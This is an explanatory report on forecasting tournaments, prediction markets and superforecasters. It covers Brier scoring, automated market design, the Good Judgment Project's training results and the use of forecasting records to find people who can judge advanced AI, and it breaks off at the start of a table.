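# Finding and training expert forecasters for advanced AI, and the role of prediction markets

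## What are forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and superforecasters?

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so observers can read the price as a probability. Most people use tournaments and markets for the probabilities, but both also produce a record of who was right, which some people who worry about advanced AI hope to use. Nobody can yet check a person's judgment about how the technology will turn out over decades, and a degree or a senior post is weak evidence that someone forecasts accurately. A long run of scored forecasts on elections, wars and product launches might show who reasons well under uncertainty, and those people could then help to judge what advanced AI will do.

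In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* announced that Peter Wildeford had come first among 2,975 entrants in the blog's yearly forecasting contest. Wildeford was already known, since he helps to lead the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, nonetheless took the result as a reason for readers to trust Wildeford's opinions on geopolitics. The hope of finding expert forecasters for advanced AI depends on the same inference, from a good record on one set of questions to trust on others.

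### How a tournament scores forecasts

Organisers can score a forecast only after someone rules on what happened, so they set the criteria for each question's resolution (the ruling on how it turned out) in advance. "Will tensions rise on the Korean peninsula?" is too vague to resolve, but a referee can check whether North Korea tested a missile before a stated date. However, GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rules page of a public forecasting site, explains that a question covering only one or two well-defined scenarios can miss other ways the same important event might unfold.

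The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. For each possible answer, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability for each answer, and o is 1 if that answer turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance also gives a 20% chance that it won't happen. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

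| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some researchers count only the "yes" answer, which halves every score in the table. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in its results. Anyone comparing scores from two studies has to check first that they use the same scale.

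The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. If she reports either 100% or 60%, it is 0.40. In general, a person who believes p and reports f has an expected score of 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and some rules that seem natural lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely would expect 0.68 points for saying so and 0.80 points for claiming to be certain, so a leaderboard using this rule would favour people who exaggerate.

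### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score measures two abilities together, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

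An example in Brier's original paper shows that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Someone who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.42. The real forecaster, who varied the probabilities from one occasion to the next, got a better score of 0.19.

In the reverse case, a forecaster says 60% on each of the three wet occasions and 40% on each of the seven dry ones. This forecaster has perfect discrimination, since every wet occasion got a higher number than every dry one, but poor calibration, since it rained every time the forecast was 60% and never when it was 40%. The score is 0.32. A client who spotted the pattern could read "60%" as "yes" and "40%" as "no" and be right about the rain every time.

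Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard arithmetic behind this:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events, so in the rain example it is 0.42 for everyone. The person who always says 30% scores 0.42 + 0 − 0 = 0.42. The 60/40 forecaster scores 0.42 + 0.32 − 0.42 = 0.32.

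Discrimination is probably more useful than calibration for identifying talented forecasters. A person can be well calibrated by quoting the historical frequency of rain every day, but has to know more than that to tell the wet days from the dry ones. The distinction is harder to interpret in a real tournament because, as Merkle and Hartman point out, questions that range from elections to disease counts have no meaningful common base rate against which to measure either ability.

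Their main example is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. To handle forecasts that changed over time, the organisers calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged over the days, and then averaged over the questions. A forecaster who reached the right answer three months before a question closed therefore scored much better than one who reached it the day before. Researchers use the term "prediction poll" for a system like this, which asks people directly for probabilities, scores them and combines their answers.

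### How a market price becomes a probability

Traders in a prediction market express their forecasts by buying and selling contracts, without having to state a probability. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at $0.30. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 40% chance expects each contract to be worth $0.40, a profit of $0.10 on each one she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, while someone who thinks the chance is 20% will sell and push it down. The price settles when nobody wants to trade further, and people read a price of $0.30 as a probability of about 30%.

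A prediction market's price only approximates what traders believe. People stop trading when they do not want to take on more risk, which can happen well before the price reaches their own estimate, and a trader with a lot of money can move the price further than one with little.

Many prediction markets use an order book, which economists call a continuous double auction. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens only when a buyer's price matches a seller's. This works well when there are many traders, but on an obscure question the best offer to buy may be $0.28 and the best offer to sell $0.45, and the last recorded price may be a week old.

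The economist Robin Hanson designed a way round this. In the market that Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes, people trade with a computer program that always offers a price. Nobody has to wait for a partner. With contracts that pay $100, the program sets the price of a "yes" contract as follows:

price of yes = $100 × e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

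The two q's are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought. The liquidity parameter, b, determines how far each purchase moves the price.

Atanasov and colleagues work through an example from a play-money market in the IARPA tournament, where b was 250. Before anyone has traded, both q's are zero and the price is $50.00. A trader then buys 100 "yes" contracts, which raises q_yes/b to 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.492, and 1.492/(1.492 + 1) is 0.5987, the new price is $59.87. Because the price rises as she buys, she pays an average of about $55 per contract. The total is about $5,500, more than half of the $10,000 in play money each trader started with. With b at 1,000, the same purchase would have raised the price only to $52.50.

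The program can lose money, which a sponsor has to cover, but the loss is capped. For a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is the payout times b times the natural logarithm of 2. In this example that is about $17,300 in play money, however many people trade. Hanson designed the market so that each trader in effect replaces the previous forecast with a new one and collects the difference between the two forecasts' scores. The scores come from a logarithmic rule, which is proper in the same sense as the Brier score. The sponsor therefore pays only for the total improvement between the first forecast and the last. If the event happens, the buyer in the example makes about $4,500 for having moved the forecast from 50% to 59.87%. If it does not, she loses the $5,500.

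There is good experimental evidence that the design helps. Atanasov and colleagues report a 147-question trial in which organisers randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to one type of market or the other. The automated market gave more accurate probabilities, and its advantage was largest on questions with few traders. Many detailed questions about AI policy would presumably attract few traders.

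### Why profit and accuracy can come apart

Tournament organisers have everyone's probabilities, so they can rank people by accuracy, but market operators see only trades. If someone buys a contract at $0.30, she presumably thinks it is worth more than that, but the operator can't tell how much more. The natural way to rank traders is therefore by earnings. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which compared the two systems with more than 2,400 participants, had traders compete on earnings and people in prediction polls compete on Brier scores.

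A trader's earnings depend on both her accuracy and how much she stakes. If one trader spends $1,000 on ten-cent contracts and the event happens, she makes $9,000. Another who makes a hundred $20 bets, each with an expected return of 10%, can expect to make $200. The first trader is far ahead because of one outcome, and that outcome doesn't show whether she saw something others had missed or made a lucky guess. Atanasov and colleagues note that this cannot happen to the same degree with Brier scores, because no single question can add more than 2 points.

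A trader can profit without predicting anything. If "yes" sells for $0.55 and "no" for $0.42, buying both costs $0.97 and guarantees a return of $1. An accurate forecaster can also earn nothing, because someone whose estimates always match the market price has no reason to trade. In a tournament, the same estimates might score well. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that ranking people by profit also discourages them from forecasting on long-term questions. A trader who can double her money by Christmas has little reason to tie it up until 2040, and many of the questions people care about most in AI are long-term.

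In September 2026, contest rankings and trading profits gave very different pictures of the small AI forecasting industry. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported on the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which start-ups had entered AI forecasters (language models set up to produce probabilities). FutureSearch's system came fifth, and the firm had made about 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting on Kalshi, a commercial prediction market. A rival firm, Preseen, missed the top five, but one of its developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The results are hard to compare because the contest and the market had different questions, and the developer's bets were not the firm's contest entry. His profit may reflect better judgment on the questions he chose, a willingness to stake nearly everything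 repeatedly, or luck, and the profit alone is not enough to tell which.

Accuracy rankings have their own weaknesses. People can improve an average Brier score by answering only easy questions. GJ Open addresses this by comparing each forecaster's score with the crowd's median score on the same question and counting skipped questions as zero. But this rewards forecasters for answering only when the crowd looks wrong. The organisers of the IARPA experiments gave people their group's average score on any question they skipped, which creates a similar incentive.

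Relative scores can also reward outright cheating. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a forecaster could open many puppet accounts and use them to enter bad forecasts on questions she had answered herself. This would make her own record look better by comparison, but it would worsen the combined forecast that the platform's clients rely on.

### Superforecasters and the main organisations

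The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, the university research team that won the IARPA tournament. After each season, the project gave the title to the top 2% of the people in each of its experimental groups, ranking members of prediction polls by Brier score and market traders by earnings. By the fourth season, 261 superforecasters were taking part. People now use the term more loosely, for almost anyone with an excellent forecasting record.

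The project's commercial successor, Good Judgment Inc, runs GJ Open, where anybody can practise forecasting and build a track record. The company still appoints superforecasters, and GJ Open now lists good comments and collegiality as criteria alongside accuracy.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform and public benefit corporation. Its users submit probabilities and do not trade. It uses a selected group of Pro Forecasters as a human benchmark for AI systems. It also offers $175,000 a year in prizes to people who enter bots in its tournaments (Metaculus, 2026).

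Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money and lets users write their own questions.

Kalshi is a real-money exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It is by far the largest prediction market and claims more than 75% of all trading, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026). Its main rival, Polymarket, began as a cryptocurrency-based market. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that both companies make most of their money from sports. The largest rewards for trading skill are therefore on questions that have little to do with AI. The same article reports that attorneys general in several states have sued both companies for running illegal gambling operations. The companies reply that their contracts are financial derivatives.

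The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting and does not run a market. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, works there with the economist Ezra Karger. Its ForecastBench project regularly puts the same questions to superforecasters, members of the public and AI systems. In the first results, from 2024, the superforecasters clearly outperformed every model. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the best AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions of this kind.

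## Are prediction markets and tournaments meant to find skilled forecasters?

An organiser might run a forecasting contest to get an accurate probability, to find people with good judgment, or to make participants think more carefully. The founders of the best-known markets and tournaments mostly wanted the probability. Many also expected skilled people to do well and gain influence, but they usually valued this because it would make the probability more accurate.

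### Hanson's betting markets for science

Robin Hanson had the idea of betting on scientific questions in 1988 and called it "idea futures". In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed that people bet on disputed questions, that judges eventually settle the bets, and that journalists and officials meanwhile treat the odds as the expert consensus.

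One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. Hanson imagines Wegener opening a market on his theory and offering a small bet at odds that imply at least a 20% chance that he is right. If his opponents ignore the bet, that estimate stands, and to lower it they have to risk their own money.

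Hanson wanted such markets to reveal good forecasters. His example was Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, who was betting against odds based on the British weather service's forecasts. Corbyn had won 80% of about 25 bets a month for six months, but the service would not take him seriously. Hanson thought Corbyn had earned a hearing. But even an impressive record can be hard to interpret. Hanson estimated the chance of such a run by luck at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were.

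Hanson also tells a story with almost the opposite lesson about finding talent. A foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, so it subsidises a betting market on the answer. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement, quietly places bets, publishes its result and makes $400,000 when the odds move. Hanson counts it as an advantage that the foundation never has to work out which laboratory is best, since funders can choose questions "without choosing people or methods". His later web page, *Idea Futures*, has the same mixture of aims. The odds are meant to serve as the best expert consensus, and as a result real experts would earn money while "clueless pundits would learn to stay away".

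### What the US intelligence agencies paid for

The tournament that produced the superforecasters began with a call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). The agency wanted better ways to combine the judgments of many analysts, and it set no target for finding good individual forecasters. Its targets required each research team's combined forecast to beat the simple average of a separate group of forecasters by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third.

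IARPA warned in its call that a method whose success depended critically on the volunteers a team had recruited would probably not work inside the agencies, where the mix of analysts would vary unpredictably. Teams could collect information about their forecasters, including past accuracy and thinking style, but the stated purpose was to decide how much weight to give each judgment. IARPA also limited training to what the software could deliver in a short time, and rewards to things like certificates and pins.

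Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, write that the agencies designed the tournaments to explore strategies for producing accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project won with a strategy of picking out the top performers each year and putting them in elite teams. The project identified skilled forecasters to improve the group forecast that IARPA was going to score.

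Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues described tournaments as having purposes beyond finding skilled forecasters. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) defines them as competitions that reveal which individuals, teams or algorithms forecast more accurately, and on which topics. Its subtitle adds the aims of greater transparency and better debate. Tetlock titled one session of his *Edge Master Class 2015* "Prying Open Closed Minds in Unnecessarily Polarized Debates". A tournament that served these aims could be worthwhile even if nobody used its probabilities and everyone already knew who the best forecasters were.

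### Metaculus, Manifold and "info finance"

Metaculus has all three aims. Its charter commitments include developing the forecasting community, informing people who serve the public good, and giving the public access to forecasts. Its *FAQ* describes prediction as both a lasting talent and a skill people can develop, and invites users to build a track record as proof of their ability.

Metaculus also recruits from those records. To become a Pro Forecaster, a user normally needs a high combined score on the site's leaderboards, at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects and a year's experience. The company also looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly and disagree politely. It recruited more than 30 candidates in 2022, in response to rising global uncertainty when war broke out in Ukraine. The site is therefore a small source of talent, but its recruits are hired to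 do more forecasting, for clients who pay for probabilities and written explanations.

Manifold's founders cared most about making markets easy to create. Their launch post gave the example "Will my date with [X] go well?", a question that anyone can bet on and that the person who asked it settles. Winning that bet might show only that the trader knows the couple. The founders did rely on a kind of selection, because traders who are right keep their play money to bet again and so have more influence over later prices than those who are wrong. But a reader who wants the probability doesn't need to know who those traders are.

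Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is even less concerned with finding talent. In his essay on "info finance", which Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes at length, he proposes starting with a fact that someone wants to know and then designing a market to reveal it. One application is a decision market, which compares two choices by some measure of success, M. People trade on which choice the decision-maker will make, and on contracts that pay M if she makes a particular choice and nothing otherwise.

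Suppose traders give choice A a 40% chance, and a contract that pays M dollars if she chooses A costs $24. Traders then expect M to be about 24/0.4 = 60 under A. If B has a 60% chance and its contract costs $30, they expect M to be about 30/0.6 = 50 under B, so the market favours A.

Buterin expects AI to make such markets much cheaper. Small markets often work badly because a skilled person won't spend a day on research to win a few hundred dollars. An AI system might do the research for far less, and Buterin thinks even a market with $10 of trading could then give a reasonably good answer. A market with only AI traders could serve his purpose without identifying any skilled people.

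### Which rules suit which purpose

These aims sometimes call for different rules.

| Purpose | Who should enter | Track records | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a probability | Anyone, or only people with good records | Useful to an operator who weights forecasts; readers can do without them | Anonymous accounts can help |
| Find skilled people | Anyone, at least at first | Recruiters must be able to see them | One lasting account per person, and eventually a name |
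| Improve thinking | Anyone, including poor forecasters | Participants must see their own | Named or anonymous |

The first two purposes conflict most over anonymity. In a story in Hanson's 1990 paper, a food company wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It considers betting heavily to push the odds down, but employees who knew it was bluffing could bet against it anonymously, so it gives up and accepts the market's odds. Anonymous bets like these would keep the price accurate, but nobody would find out who had been right.

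Hanson also wanted traders to be able to build reputations, so he added an optional rule. When placing a bet, traders could commit to making it public on a set date, and only those bets would count towards a reputation score. Without this commitment, people could reveal their winning bets and hide the rest. He thought such scores might compete with university grades and publication counts.

The two largest markets handle identity differently. Kalshi uses named accounts, while Polymarket uses pseudonymous ones (*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, 2026). Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so a recruiter can study an account's whole history but may not know who owns it.

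The account may also belong to someone with inside information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts for possible insider trading. It also mentions an enforcement action by US regulators against a soldier accused of using classified intelligence to trade a contract about Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Such a trade may well make the price more accurate, but it isn't evidence of good judgment.

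Metaculus attaches scores to usernames and publishes leaderboards, which suits recruitment better. It also hides the crowd's forecast when a question first opens. Metaculus says it does this to stop the earliest predictions from swaying later ones, but hiding the forecast presumably also makes it harder to build a record by copying.

### Should only the best forecasters take part?

Once a contest has identified its best forecasters, the organiser could rely on them alone. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds with strong records forecast more accurately than large mixed ones, and they advise managers to use the small crowds. In Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson agrees that this makes sense for a manager who can put some 150 questions to 1,300 people over four years and has a trusted subordinate to choose the elite. He is more interested in public institutions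 such as law, policy and science, where people distrust each other's motives.

Hanson applies the advice to the stock market. If restricting entry improves accuracy, governments could hold contests with pretend money and let only the top 2% of contestants speculate with real money. He thinks this might well make share prices more accurate, but he opposes it, mainly because the body that certified traders would be pressured to favour some groups and keep newcomers out. The pressure would be greater if market prices settled official questions of law or science. For now he would let as many people as possible trade, "even foreigners".

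Hanson gives no example of a forecasting contest that this has happened to, so his argument rests on its plausibility. Contests certainly leave room for discretion. By his account, Atanasov and colleagues admit that they chose the 2% cut-off somewhat arbitrarily, and Metaculus has to judge whose comments are clear and polite. One commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that Mellers and Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, founded a company that sells forecasts. People in a position to certify forecasters often have something to gain from it, though that doesn't make the study's data wrong.

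The harm a captured certifier could do depends on what the certificate is for. If only certified people can move an official price, a biased certifier can keep its opponents out by refusing to certify them. If the certificate only helps someone get hired, people without it can still publish forecasts and build a record elsewhere. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against public markets open only to an elite than against using contests to recruit people for work on AI.

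His other main argument is that winning speculators profit mostly from the losses of weaker ones, so excluding the weak leaves the strong with less to win and less reason to do research. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) provides some evidence for this from about a day of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. The market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, gained $45,300, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. These contracts are close to pure gambling, so the results may not apply to questions that take longer to resolve.

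Buterin accepts that markets now work this way, but The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) quotes him as calling it "cursed" to rely too much on people who lose money, because doing so gives platforms a reason to encourage uninformed trading.

A sponsor can avoid the problem by paying the winners, as Hanson says, and his automated market lets a sponsor do this at a capped cost. The argument also doesn't apply to prediction polls, where nobody's score depends on taking money from someone else. An elite-only contest on AI questions is therefore feasible if someone pays for it.

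Several commenters defend open entry on different grounds. One argues that "you need the open market to find the elite 2% in the first place". An open contest is needed, since the elite in the study came out of a much larger group and nobody could have named them beforehand. But the final forecast doesn't have to come from an open market, because an organiser can let everyone compete in the first year and use only the best in the second. Metaculus does something similar when it recruits Pro Forecasters from its public site.

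Another commenter argues that markets select an elite without any help, because accurate traders grow richer until they crowd out the rest. A reply in the same thread accepts this but says that explicit selection can be faster. A simple model gives an idea of how much faster. Suppose each trader divides all her money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to her own probabilities. The price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. After each question, the ratio between two traders' wealth changes as follows:

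new ratio = old ratio × (first trader's probability for what happened / second trader's probability for what happened)

Suppose the answer to 80% of a series of questions is "yes", and one trader always says 80% while another always says 50%. Over five typical questions, four of them "yes", the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of (0.8/0.5)⁴ × (0.2/0.5), or about 2.6. If they start with equal wealth, the first trader would be ten times as rich as the second after about 12 questions. If the second trader always says 75% instead, the factor is only about 1.04, and the same lead takes around 330 questions, or more than three years at the rate of about 100 a year that IARPA planned.

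In this model, the market gets rid of terrible forecasters quickly but takes years to separate the very good from the fairly good. Real markets could be slower, since losers can deposit more money and new ones keep arriving. Limits on bet sizes also stop better traders from using the wealth they have won, which is a reason to abolish the limits, as some commenters want.

Open entry may reduce accuracy less than the elite-crowd result suggests, at least on popular questions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the make-up of Kalshi's traders did not distort its election prices, even though the platform's demographics leaned towards Donald Trump's supporters. However, those prices closely followed other betting sites, so better-informed traders elsewhere may have kept them accurate.

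For some years, Metaculus published a forecast that weighted users by past performance, alongside a community forecast that ignored track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports Brier scores of 0.107 for the weighted forecast and 0.108 for the community forecast, an improvement of less than 1%. Weighting may have helped so little because the site's users were already an unusually capable group.

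### How far the claim is true

The people who run the big commercial markets rarely mention finding talent. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, told Fortune (2024) that its prices were "invaluable real-time info". A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), lists five benefits of prediction markets: monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning for policy changes, checking leaders' claims and producing new information. Finding good forecasters isn't one of them, and the writer doubts that the markets deliver even some of the five.

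The commentator Richard Hanania used to think that pundits and professors might start betting on prediction markets, which would help the public decide whom to believe. He now thinks this won't happen unless someone combines the money with prestige. He still thinks markets have improved debate a little, because people can now ask a pundit who makes a wild prediction why he hasn't bet on it.

The Good Judgment Project's yearly selection and Metaculus' recruitment of Pro Forecasters can fairly be described as meant to find talent, but the programme that IARPA commissioned can't. Markets are meant to find talent only in the weaker sense that Hanson and Manifold's founders wanted accurate traders to gain money and influence, which can happen without anyone learning who those traders are.

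## Can skilled forecasters be found and trained?

Tournaments can find people who stay more accurate than their peers from one year to the next, and an hour of training makes ordinary volunteers somewhat more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments inside the IARPA tournament while trying to win it. The project's results are good evidence about questions that resolve within about a year. They are weaker evidence about why the best forecasters are so good, and almost no evidence about whether those forecasters can predict events decades ahead.

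### How the Good Judgment Project worked

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched the project in 2011. They wanted to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction, and whether training or other help could improve performance (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016, *Superforecasting*). Their team was one of five from universities in the tournament, which recruited more than 25,000 forecasters over four years. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second season.

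Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two seasons. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project paid anyone who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second. Payment did not depend on accuracy, which was rewarded only with a place on a leaderboard.

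The first season began with 2,246 people, whom the project randomly assigned to 12 conditions. Some received no training, some took a course in probability, and some took a course in building scenarios. Within each of these groups, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, some joined teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market. Because the assignment was random, the project could attribute differences between the groups to the training or the teamwork.

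At the end of the season, the project took the five best performers from each condition and put these 60 people in five elite teams of 12. It called them the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%.

### Did the best forecasters stay ahead?

The 60 superforecasters showed no regression to the mean in the second season, although the project's researchers had expected at least some. If luck had decided the first season's rankings, their scores would have fallen back to about the same level as everyone else's. The table gives average Brier scores in the second season, grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

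| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams, but much of their advantage came from better discrimination.

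Mellers et al. report that superforecasters as a group did not regress to the mean two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, a summary of Tetlock's findings, about 70% of individual superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If reaching the top 2% were pure luck, only about 2% of those who did it once would have done it again the next year.

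Mellers et al. find support for four mutually reinforcing explanations of why superforecasters stayed ahead: cognitive ability and style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a richer environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

The best evidence that superforecasters were partly discovered comes from people who never had that title or joined an elite team. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 forecasters who took part in both seasons, excluding superforecasters. It identified the 100 best and 100 worst performers after the first 25 questions had closed, when they had answered about 15 each on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart. But some of the gap presumably reflects training and teamwork, because many people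 stayed in the same experimental condition for both years.

Effort mattered too. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. They also answered more questions, 95 compared with 61. Daily scoring favored people who kept up with the news. But superforecasters were already far ahead in the first week, before most revisions could have made much difference, so diligent updating can't fully explain their lead.

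The experiment gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of ordinary teamwork, because the project assigned people to teams at random. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, according to a figure from Tetlock quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Team members who commented more were also more accurate. Members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

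The effect of the label is the hardest to isolate, because all 60 people got it at the same time as their able teammates. In the 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues compare the combination to a "steroid injection". To measure the label's effect alone, the project would have needed to give it to some forecasters chosen at random, or to leave some of the top scorers working alone without it. An organisation that wants accurate forecasts hardly needs to separate the two, since it can copy both. The distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to hire one superforecaster for an ordinary office, because she would leave her teammates behind.

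### What an hour of training does

The training took about 45 minutes in the first season and never more than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how it changed over four years. In the first year, the scenario course taught people to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already learn to do. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar things have happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where these exist, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. The project later merged the two courses. In the third year it added a political section on powerful individuals, institutional rules, other people's perspectives and unexpected shocks, and named the result CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its ten principles.

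The C stands for "comparison classes", which Chang and colleagues illustrate with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies had judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. By the paper's count, about 13% of the world's countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at the time. An analyst who started from those figures might still have reached a high probability because of specific evidence about Iraq, but she would have had to ask whether that evidence was strong enough to justify raising her estimate so far.

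Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four seasons. In the first, people who took the probability course had an average Brier score of 0.38, which was 10% better than the 0.42 of untrained people. The scenario course helped about as much. The improvement was 12% in the second season, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains are useful for an hour of training, but they are much smaller than the gap between trained people and superforecasters. In the middle weeks of the second-season questions, training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 0.03, and superforecasters were a further 0.17 ahead.

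Training also helped people less when they worked in teams. In the second season, untrained people who worked alone were much less accurate than all the other groups, while trained and untrained teams finished with the same score in the last week. Perhaps teammates caught mistakes that the course would have taught each person to catch alone.

The benefit lasted at least until the end of each season, about nine months after the course. It is unclear how much longer it would last, because people could reopen the material at any time and the project offered a revised course the following year.

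Nobody has established which parts of the course work. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores, and the political principles as a group made no difference. Explanations that used a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, were associated with worse scores, probably because people write post-mortems after bad forecasts. Forecasters also chose which principles to apply to each question, so the result for comparison classes doesn't prove that teaching them alone would be enough.

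### Does practice alone help?

There is little sign that experience without training improves forecasting, and Chang and colleagues found no significant effect. In the second season, untrained people who had already forecast for a year had the same average Brier score as untrained newcomers, 0.39. In the third season, the returning group did slightly worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33 (lower is better). The third-season comparison is not entirely fair, since some of the "newcomers" came from other teams in the IARPA programme and had presumably forecast before. In both seasons, the best forecasters from the previous year had also left the group to join the elite teams. Still, if experience alone were an effective way to learn forecasting, a year of it should have produced some visible improvement.

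They did find that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and they call this "targeted practice". The name may be misleading, because the correlation doesn't show whether practice caused the improvement. Someone who returns to a question five times might become a better forecaster through the repetition, or might just have more recent information than someone who answers it once.

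In Mellers and colleagues' study of the 743 forecasters, scores on an intelligence test in which people complete abstract patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.22 for the first 50 questions and only 0.10 for the last 50. This is a better hint that forecasters improve with practice, which may have helped lower scorers catch up. But practice is slow, since the average question stayed open for more than three months and people learned how they had done only after it closed.

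### Faster ways to spot skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend the Good Judgment Project's method to anyone who can afford it: recruit thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. For everyone else, they reviewed more than 20 manuscripts and collected over 40 other measures of skill, then recalculated a selection of them on the project's data. They sort the measures into five groups, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

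- past accuracy
- agreement with other forecasters
- behaviour, such as how often people update
- psychological tests
- expertise, including knowledge tests and the details on a CV

Mellers and colleagues' study of the 743 forecasters shows roughly how strong some of these signals are. A negative correlation means people with more of the quality were more accurate.

| Signal | Correlation with Brier score |
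|---|---|
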